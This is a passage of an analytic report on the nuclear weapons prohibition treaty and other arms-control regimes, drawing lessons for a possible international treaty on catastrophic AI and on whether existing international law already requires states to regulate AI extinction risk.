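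### Safeguards, victims and withdrawal

Members without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material. Article 3 obliges them to keep any inspection agreements they already have and to conclude a standard comprehensive agreement if they lack one. It does not oblige them to adopt the agency's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites. A former nuclear power must meet a higher standard, with an agreement that gives credible assurance that no undeclared material or activity remains anywhere in the country.

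Article 6 of the treaty also requires each member to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear weapons have harmed, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other members must help if they can. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons is responsible for assisting the countries it harmed, but no state that has done either is a member. The main duty therefore falls on countries such as Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs.

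A member of the prohibition treaty may withdraw, with twelve months' notice, if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause but requires only three months' notice. Under the prohibition treaty, a country that is at war when the notice period ends stays bound until the war is over, so a government could not lawfully leave during an invasion and start building a bomb. A country that fears attack gives up much more by accepting this rule than one with no enemies and no nuclear programme.

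### 101 states, but no nuclear powers

In November 2026, 101 of the 197 eligible states had signed or joined the treaty, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). ICAN gave the same total in a message reposted in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reports that the total first reached more than half of eligible states when Kyrgyzstan signed on 26 September 2025.

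The figure of 101 combines full parties and signatories. Full parties have ratified the treaty, or acceded to it without signing first, and its prohibitions bind them. Signatories have signed but not ratified, so the prohibitions don't yet bind them, though under the law of treaties they should not defeat the treaty's purpose while they consider ratification. After Tonga acceded in 2026, ICAN counted 75 parties and 25 signatories, in a notice in The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*. Gabon signed in September, bringing the total to 75 parties and 26 signatories, unless a signatory has ratified since.

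Norwegian People's Aid classified all 197 states at the end of 2025, before Tonga and Gabon moved up from the third row of this table. It identified supporters and opponents outside the treaty by their latest UN vote on it.

| Position, end of 2025 | Nuclear-armed | Umbrella | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parties | 0 | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| Signatories | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Other supporters | 0 | 0 | 41 | 41 |
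| Undecided | 0 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Opposed | 9 | 31 | 4 | 44 |
| Total | 9 | 33 | 155 | 197 |

A country's reliance on nuclear weapons predicts its position on the treaty far better than its exposure to their effects does. None of the 42 states that possess nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's for protection has signed. Of those relying on an ally, only Australia and Belarus are undecided, and Norwegian People's Aid notes that both governments clearly support nuclear armament. Among all other states, only four oppose the treaty (Argentina, Micronesia, Monaco and Ukraine).

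Many members had also given up the option of nuclear weapons before they joined. Sixty of the 74 parties at the end of 2025 already belonged to a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, such as the one covering Latin America. Norwegian People's Aid found that 152 states complied with all the treaty's prohibitions in 2025, while the 43 states that did not were all outside the treaty. Full compliance was easy for the members because joining required almost none of them to change what they were doing.

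A few governments have moved away from the treaty. Sweden voted for it in 2017, joined NATO in 2024 and now votes against it. The Marshall Islands, which had sued nuclear powers over disarmament, also voted for it in 2017, but Norwegian People's Aid now lists the country as undecided. The Marshall Islands has reason to be cautious because it depends on the United States for its defence, and because Article 6 would make it responsible for helping the victims of American tests while the United States stayed outside the treaty.

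Spain recently had a chance to become the first NATO member to join the treaty. Sumar, the junior party in its governing coalition, put a motion to parliament's foreign affairs committee asking the government to advance accession. ICAN wrote in *Will Spain vote to join the TPNW on Tuesday* that it expected the government's support. Público's *La abstención del PSOE impide que el Congreso apruebe la propuesta* (2026) reports that the motion failed on 22 September because the Socialists, the senior party, abstained. They said they shared the goal of disarmament but wanted to move together with NATO allies, a position that would keep every ally out of the treaty if each waited for the others.

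Supporters of the prohibition treaty point out that treaties take time to gain members. Norwegian People's Aid compares its growth with that of the treaties on biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation, which followed a broadly similar pattern, though both had more members at the same age. The numerical comparison is fair, but the United States and the Soviet Union helped write those two treaties and belonged to them from the time they took effect, so the early members included the countries with the most to give up.

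### The first review conference

The treaty's members held their first formal review at the UN in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Xolisa Mabhongo, a South African ambassador, presided, according to ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by video and urged every remaining country to ratify, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports. More countries took part than at any earlier meeting of members, according to ICAN.

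Arete News reports that the conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) quotes the declaration's attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". Members also called on all other states to join and adopted a plan for recruiting them. *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, by the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026), describes a passage expressing alarm at rhetoric that normalises the spread of nuclear weapons and at moves to deploy new types.

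The conference reached consensus more easily than reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have, because no nuclear-armed state was there to object. Funding was harder to agree on. Members agreed on a mechanism through which countries can request and offer help for victims of nuclear use and testing, but participation is voluntary, and they deferred the trust fund that would have provided steady funding. The nuclear-armed states, which include some of the world's richest countries and caused nearly all the damage, have not joined, so the members have to find the money among themselves.

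### Warheads and spending

There is no evidence that the ban has reduced any nuclear arsenal. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, 144 fewer than a year earlier. That fall came entirely from Russia and the United States dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use has risen every year since the treaty's adoption, from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 in early 2026. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals in 2025, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its own for the first time in decades.

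Norwegian People's Aid attributes the increase to strained American alliances, Russia's war against Ukraine, and uncertainty about China, so blaming the ban treaty would be unfair. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) also notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Arsenals might have grown even faster without the ban, but nobody has found a decision by a nuclear power that suggests this.

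Spending has also risen. ICAN estimates that the nine countries together spent $72.9 billion on nuclear weapons in 2019 and $100.2 billion in 2024, a 37 percent rise, though more than half of that is inflation. The totals are rough because several of these governments hide their budgets, but ICAN wants the treaty to succeed, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the increase.

### Banks and pension funds

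The treaty's effect on investors is more promising, because a bank can stop financing an arms manufacturer without military approval. Article 1 doesn't mention financing, because the negotiators could not agree to include it. But Norwegian People's Aid treats owning shares in the nuclear arms industry as a possible form of prohibited assistance. Under that interpretation, members would have to keep public funds out of the industry, and perhaps restrict private investment too.

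ICAN and PAX, a Dutch peace group, count the financial institutions with substantial investments in companies that make nuclear weapons. They found 338 in 2021 and 260 in early 2025. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, was one of the biggest early investors to leave. It announced in January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, that it would sell such holdings. ABP cited social and international changes, and the timing suggests that the treaty may plausibly have had some influence.

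The investment figures are less encouraging. Between the groups' 2024 and 2025 reports, the number of investors fell from 287 to 260, but the value of their shares and bonds rose from $477 billion to $514 billion. If one fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, and rising defence budgets make the shares more attractive. Norway's state pension fund had begun excluding nuclear weapons producers by 2006, long before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not cause every later exclusion. The ban has given investors a respectable reason to leave the industry, but there is no sign that any manufacturer is short of money as a result.

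### Allies and voters

Supporters hoped that umbrella states would observe the treaty's meetings first and join later. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the members' first meeting in 2022, and all but the Netherlands came back in 2023. Norwegian People's Aid reports that none of the 31 umbrella states opposed to the treaty attended the March 2025 meeting, which it links to the tense security situation in Europe. Australia is undecided, and the deputy speaker of its lower house was due to observe the 2026 conference, according to Kawasaki. Observing did not commit any of these governments to anything, and the European ones stopped when the threat from Russia made it politically awkward.

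In some of these countries, the public supports the treaty much more than the government does. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan for *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020). About 75 percent favoured joining, but Japan's government has not joined. *When Do the Dutch Want to Join the Nuclear Ban Treaty?* (2021), by Michal Onderco and colleagues, found that Dutch respondents supported joining much more if allies or nuclear-armed states joined too.

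These surveys measure what people think of the treaty, but they can't show that it changed anyone's mind about nuclear weapons. Japanese opposition to the weapons predates the treaty by decades. Onderco and colleagues found that Germans and the Dutch became more accepting of nuclear weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so any effect the ban had on their views was smaller than that of a nearby war.

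### Could the ban bind states outside it?

NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a guide by an American non-proliferation group, says that international law has prohibited nuclear weapons, as it does chemical and biological weapons, since the ban took effect. This is true for the treaty's members, but it would be true for other states only if the ban had become customary law.

A treaty rule can become customary international law. The leading case is *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), in which Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a 1958 treaty's rule for dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The International Court of Justice accepted that very widespread and representative participation in a treaty might be enough to create a customary rule, provided it included the states whose interests were specially affected. It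 ruled for West Germany, partly because the number of ratifications was, "though respectable, hardly sufficient".

Seventy-five parties would also be a respectable number, but it is well under half the world's states and includes none of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. Supporters can answer that victims of testing are specially affected too, and Norwegian People's Aid counts fifteen states that tests directly harmed. That is a good reason to give more weight to the views of Kazakhstan and Kiribati, but a representative practice would need to include both the states harmed by testing and the countries whose weapons the rule would take away.

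The nuclear powers began objecting the day the treaty was adopted. The United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They also "would not accept any claim" that the treaty reflected customary law or contributed to its development. India and Pakistan made similar declarations that summer. In October 2018 China and Russia joined the three Western powers in a statement that the treaty would not bind them and set no new standards or norms. NATO rejected the customary law argument in December 2020, a month before the treaty took effect.

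Those statements were clear, public and early, as the rule on persistent objectors requires. The nuclear powers can repeat them each year when the General Assembly votes on a resolution urging countries to join the treaty. All nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel and North Korea, voted against the resolution in 2025. If a customary ban did form, they would have a strong claim to be exempt from it.

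They probably don't need the exemption, because opposition from nine nuclear-armed states and 31 of their allies is too broad for a general rule to form. The exemption would matter only if the allies changed sides. If most of NATO joined the treaty, for example, a general ban might become plausible, and the remaining nuclear powers would have to rely on their record of objections. This gives the treaty's supporters a legal reason, as well as a political one, to concentrate on the allies.

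A better legal argument relies on existing law. In the treaty's preamble, the parties state that any use of nuclear weapons would be contrary to the law of armed conflict. That law already binds the nuclear powers, and Russia, Britain and the United States accepted in their 1995 pleadings to the Court that it governs nuclear weapons. A government that has accepted a rule remains bound by it even if it objects to a later treaty that interprets the rule. The preamble is therefore useful evidence of what 75 states believe existing law requires. The nuclear powers can still reply that they accepted the rule but not this interpretation, and that other countries cannot settle the rule's meaning for them.

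This argument also covers only the use of nuclear weapons. No general rule of humanitarian law forbids a state from possessing them, and supporters of the treaty had campaigned to "fill the legal gap" on possession. That slogan helped win votes for a treaty, but it weakens the argument that the weapons were illegal all along.

### Would the Court answer differently now?

Several lawyers and official bodies have taken a firmer line than the International Court of Justice did in 1996. In *General Comment No. 36* (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded that using nuclear weapons, or threatening to, is "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and can be an international crime. The committee gave the right to life a larger role than the Court had, because the Court used the law of war to determine which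 killings were arbitrary. The committee's comments carry weight but don't bind states.

Red Cross lawyers Louis Maresca and Eleanor Mitchell put more emphasis on the facts. *The Human Costs and Legal Consequences of Nuclear Weapons under International Humanitarian Law* (2015) argued that what people had learned since 1996 about the weapons' effects made lawful use even more doubtful. Moxley's complaint about the missing risk analysis would also make new judges more likely to doubt that use could be lawful, while the deeper reliance on deterrence that Baldus described would make them less likely to.

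The Court would probably still find that no comprehensive and universal ban exists. In 1996 the judges said that states usually outlaw weapons of mass destruction by name, and a treaty now does this for nuclear weapons. But the treaty is not universal. Schwebel asked why states would write a treaty creating the African nuclear-weapon-free zone if customary law already made the weapons illegal, and the same question applies to the ban treaty. The practice of deterrence has also spread, since NATO has doubled its membership since 1996 and now includes countries, such as Sweden and Finland, that were neutral or non-aligned then.

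The survival clause, which passed only on a casting vote, is much less secure. Given better evidence about fallout, famine and the limits of medical help, new judges could find that every realistic use would violate humanitarian law, even in extreme self-defence. They could instead openly accept a last-resort exception, as Fleischhauer did. Nobody can predict the outcome with much confidence, because it would depend on the judges and how they treated risk.

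Norwegian People's Aid classes 140 states as supporters of the treaty, which suggests that a majority in the General Assembly could put the question to the Court again. The members may have good reason to hesitate. A second opinion that repeated the first would strengthen the nuclear powers' position, and even a clear finding of illegality would be only advisory, and those powers fully intend to reject it.

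### The lesson for AI

A treaty on catastrophic AI should be judged by how much of the relevant capability it covers, not by how many governments sign it. The nuclear prohibition treaty includes 101 states but covers none of the world's 12,187 warheads. An AI ban could also attract many governments while every company able to build superintelligence worked outside it. Its assessment should consider what share of the most advanced chips, data centres and developers it covers, and whether any member has had to stop doing something it would otherwise have done. By that measure, a narrow agreement that included the United States and China would initially be worth more than a strict one with 150 members but without them.

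## Limits that did take hold: non-proliferation, test bans and outlawed weapons

The nuclear-armed states have never accepted a general ban on their own weapons, but most of them have accepted other limits. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the weapons from spreading, the main nuclear powers gave up testing in the 1990s, and for most of the past half-century treaties capped the two largest arsenals. Governments have also banned several other weapons, including poison gas and landmines. Some of these limits worked much better than others, and the differences help explain why the prohibition treaty has achieved so little.

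### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a grant-making programme on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow as costs fell.

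Four countries had nuclear weapons when Kennedy spoke. Six more have built them since (China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea). South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, leaving nine nuclear-armed countries today. Half of the eight candidates McNamara identified eventually built the bomb, but the wider spread he expected after them never happened.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. They promised not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate disarmament. The International Court of Justice later read the promise to negotiate as a duty to achieve a result. Every other party promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.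 The bargain suited the two superpowers because it restrained their rivals and allies but set no deadline for their own disarmament. France and China joined only in 1992.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count the nuclear material a country declares, compare it with the records, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it between visits. They try to detect in time the loss of a "significant quantity", which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The method works because producing this material is the hardest part of making a bomb and usually requires large plants.

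Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were weak because inspectors mostly looked where governments told them to. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Robichaud says the agency also caught Romania and North Korea secretly extracting plutonium. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, but that is voluntary and in force in about 140 states. The treaty also lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a patient government can get very close to a weapon without breaking the rules.

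### How much of the restraint came from law

Governments usually had several reasons to forgo nuclear weapons, so it is hard to isolate the treaty's effect. Robichaud attributes their restraint to alliances, export controls and inspections, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing belief that ordinary countries don't build nuclear weapons. He thinks most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb.

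Alliances mattered. The United States protected its allies on the understanding that they would not build their own nuclear weapons, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes. The Soviet Union also restrained its allies. Sweden had no protector, but it gave up its plans in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. South Africa dismantled its warheads before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty cannot have obliged it to disarm.

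Of the states that promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, only North Korea has built one. That record is evidence for the law, but it partly reflects who signed, since India, Israel and Pakistan wanted to keep the option open and never joined. The treaty did more to help states that had already decided against the bomb, because inspections let them reassure their neighbours. It also defined what counted as cheating, which gave the Security Council a basis for imposing sanctions.

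The non-proliferation system became stronger only after it had failed. In 1974 India tested a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the countries exporting nuclear equipment then agreed on common controls. Force sometimes succeeded where inspections could not, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

### The treaty in 2026

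The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, but its members can no longer agree on how to carry it out. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that their review in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States insisted on a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under inspection.

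The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version asked them only for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks. When the conference president tried to save at least an agreement on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

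An Iranian withdrawal would do much more damage than a failed review, which changes nobody's obligations. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes Tehran as facing a choice while the United States continues to wage war on it. According to the Russian magazine *Profil* (2026), an Iranian lawmaker told reporters in November that members had registered withdrawal bills in parliament. Although the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, other governments may still conclude that submitting to inspections does little to protect them from bombing.

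### The test bans

American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Protests about fallout's effects on health and the environment had pushed them towards a ban, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. The treaty has no inspectors and hardly needs them, because an explosion in the open air leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect.

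The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, and the two superpowers could not agree how many inspections to allow. Both kept testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its tests after 1963. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

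The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it by September 2026. But it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

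Yet nuclear testing has nearly stopped. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996. Since then, the only known tests have been by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, can explain only part of the halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before formal negotiations on the ban began. After roughly a thousand tests, American scientists had the data to maintain their warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. China has tested only about 45 times, so it would probably learn more from a new round than the United States would. The United States, as the strongest nuclear power, therefore has a selfish reason to prefer that nobody tests.

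The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty made it easier for states to keep refraining from nuclear tests because it gave governments an agreed rule and led them to build a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six North Korean tests. A state that tests a nuclear weapon today will almost certainly be caught doing something that nearly every other country refrains from.

The habit of not testing nuclear weapons is under strain. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary denied that any explosions were planned, and eleven months later the Council on Foreign Relations found that none had taken place. The United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020, and Trump has accused Russia of testing too. Both countries deny it (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test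 ban treaty*). Suspicion is most likely to persist about very small explosions, because they are the hardest to detect.

### The American and Russian ceilings

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, also limited the weapons they valued most. Agreements in 1972 froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. A 1987 treaty eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, and START I in 1991 began deep cuts in long-range weapons. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. It provided for 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*).

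By Robichaud's figures, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended, more than four times as many as the world has now. The treaties let each side cut its arsenal without having to guess whether the other was cheating, but they did not cause all of the decline since then. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed much of the reason for such large arsenals, and in 1991 the two presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without any treaty.

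These agreements ended when one side lost interest or trust. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002. It left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations to replace those limits. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. Trump wants a "modernized" treaty, and American officials want it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons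 and deal with China's growing arsenal. China declines to join, arguing that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

Russia's foreign minister said that his country would observe the old ceilings as long as the United States did. That may keep numbers stable for a while, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer came without verification. Analysts can count missile silos from satellite images, but they can't see how many warheads are on each missile.

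### Four weapons that states banned outright

These treaties regulated a weapon that some states kept. Governments have banned other weapons for every treaty member on the same terms.

| Weapon and treaty date | Military value at the time | United States, Russia, China | Verification | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, 1972 | Doubtful | All joined | No inspectorate | Large Soviet programme |
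| Chemical, 1993 | Moderate | All joined | Inspections of stocks and industry | Syrian attacks; nerve-agent poisonings |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Small and untested | All joined | None | No confirmed use in war |
| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Considerable for border defence | None joined | Members' reports; monitoring by campaigners | Ukrainian use, among others |

The United States could easily give up biological weapons, because germs act slowly, are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own troops. The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it hidden in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

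In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention lets members complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but it provides no inspectors. Ken Alibek, an official in the programme who also defected, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets.

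Chemical weapons were more useful. Iraq used gas effectively against poorly protected Iranian forces in the 1980s, and although masks and suits let troops survive it, the equipment slows them down. The 1993 treaty went much further than the 1925 ban on use, because it required members to destroy their stocks. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, both joined. Inspectors watched the destruction and still visit private chemical plants, under rules that industry associations helped to design. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, and by then members had destroyed all of the more than 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

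Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it hid some of its programme and used sarin and chlorine afterwards. International investigators identified the Syrian air force as responsible for several attacks. Russia then vetoed the renewal of a joint UN investigation. Britain and other governments have blamed Russia for poisoning opponents with nerve agents. The inspections exposed violations but did not always lead to punishment. Still, the treaty eliminated the two biggest arsenals, something the ban on nuclear weapons has not begun to do.

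Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. The United States was developing portable lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese manufacturer had one for sale. The Red Cross gathered doctors and lawyers who argued that deliberately blinding soldiers for life was needlessly cruel, and the Pentagon changed its policy in 1995. The resulting protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to guide bombs, measure distance or disable sensors, even if someone is blinded by accident. The ban was easy to accept because its narrow definition spared nearly every laser that generals wanted.

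### The landmine treaty and its first withdrawals

Landmines are cheap and help a small army slow a large one, yet many governments accepted the complete ban signed in Ottawa in 1997. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

The treaty also influenced states outside it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) explains that the United States refused to join because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. But it stopped producing them, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more clearance than any other country. This is the best evidence that stigma can restrain a major power that has not signed, as supporters of the nuclear ban hope.

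It is also evidence of how easily that restraint can end. The United States gave Ukraine banned mines in 2024. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographical limits on their use and let commanders decide when to deploy mines that deactivate themselves after a time.

Members have also begun to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). All five cited the threat from Russia, and all had left by 20 February 2026. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that they are the first states to withdraw from the treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

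Ukraine could not lawfully leave the landmine treaty, because a withdrawal does not take effect while a country is at war. It announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members rejected this because the treaty does not allow suspension. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that campaigners' monitors found new use of mines by Ukraine, Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. The treaty still binds 162 countries, including Ukraine, but few of them border a hostile country that might invade.

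### Do states ban only what they do not need?

Sceptics can explain much of this record by saying that governments ban weapons they never needed. The major powers gave up biological and chemical weapons and blinding lasers, none of which was central to their security, and kept their nuclear weapons. The countries that left the landmine treaty had come to fear a Russian invasion.

The explanation works less well for the Soviet Union, which signed the biological weapons treaty while preparing to build a larger programme. Soviet leaders apparently thought the weapons were useful, and signed because they expected to get away with keeping them. Whether a state needs a weapon may help predict whether it will comply with a ban, but is less useful for predicting whether it will sign one.

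It also cannot explain the nuclear ceilings. Washington and Moscow regarded their long-range missiles as vital, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy more than 2,600 shorter-range missiles that could have been used in a European war. Each side wanted these missiles largely because the other had them, so a treaty that removed both sets left each side at least as safe and with fewer missiles to pay for. A state's need for a weapon depends partly on what its rivals do, and a limit that binds those rivals can reduce that need.

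Finland's case supports the same conclusion. Its government joined the treaty in 2012, judging that it could defend the country without mines, and decided in 2025 that it could not. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, while mines had not become much more effective. The Red Cross questions whether mines retain "any operational relevance", but Finnish officers believe they do, and governments that fear invasion usually listen to their officers.

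"Need" is too vague to explain the successes by itself, since one can always say that a state that gave up a weapon did not need it. A better test is whether the strongest states holding the weapon thought they would be better off with the limit than without it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear-armed states small, the test ban protected their lead, and the ceilings on arsenals spared them a more expensive arms race. They gave up little under the biological, chemical and laser weapons treaties because they had other ways to fight. The prohibition treaty would require nuclear-armed states to give up their ultimate protection without assurance that their rivals would do the same.

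Verification mattered most where a secret violation would be valuable. Governments could ban blinding lasers without verification because a cheat would gain little, whereas hidden nuclear missiles might have changed the balance of power. They also banned biological weapons without inspections, although these weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, and one of the treaty's main sponsors violated it for two decades.

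Limits lasted when the strongest holders gained from them and when others could detect breaches. For AI, this suggests starting with the interests of the United States and China. Each would have to believe that restricting dangerous AI left it safer than an unrestricted race, for instance because it feared losing control of its own systems, and each would need to know if the other was cheating. Robichaud notes that outsiders can locate and observe the large computing clusters that train advanced models, but have trouble telling what the clusters are being used for. If that remains true, an AI treaty could repeat the mistake of the biological weapons treaty, which nearly every country signed without a way to check compliance.

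## Does existing law already restrict catastrophic AI?

A treaty on catastrophic AI would need the consent of the countries that build the systems, and they may not give it. Some lawyers think those countries already have a legal duty to limit the danger. The most developed version of this view comes from three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that every state is legally required to regulate AI to reduce the risk that it causes human extinction. The paper does not claim that building superintelligence is illegal.

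### A duty built from two bodies of law

Human rights law obliges states to protect life, but courts often want evidence of a specific danger before they find a violation. The precautionary principle tells states not to use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm, but lawyers disagree about whether and where it is binding. Druzin and colleagues use each to make up for the weakness of the other. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

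1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and applies outside environmental protection.
3. The principle requires states to act against such risks, and does not merely allow them to.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats that private companies create, including threats that may never materialise.
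5. States must therefore make laws to control the risk of extinction from AI, and supervise the companies that develop it.

Few people would dispute the first premise as it stands, since hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Critics mainly argue that such a vague probability should not have legal consequences.

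The second premise is the weakest. The standard statement of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers measures to prevent "environmental degradation". Druzin and colleagues show that treaties and courts have since applied the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, but their footnotes also cite substantial authority against their argument. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar, concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment.

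Druzin and colleagues answer that the precautionary principle was always meant to protect people, because the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns". This is a good reason for states to extend the principle to AI, but it doesn't show that they have.

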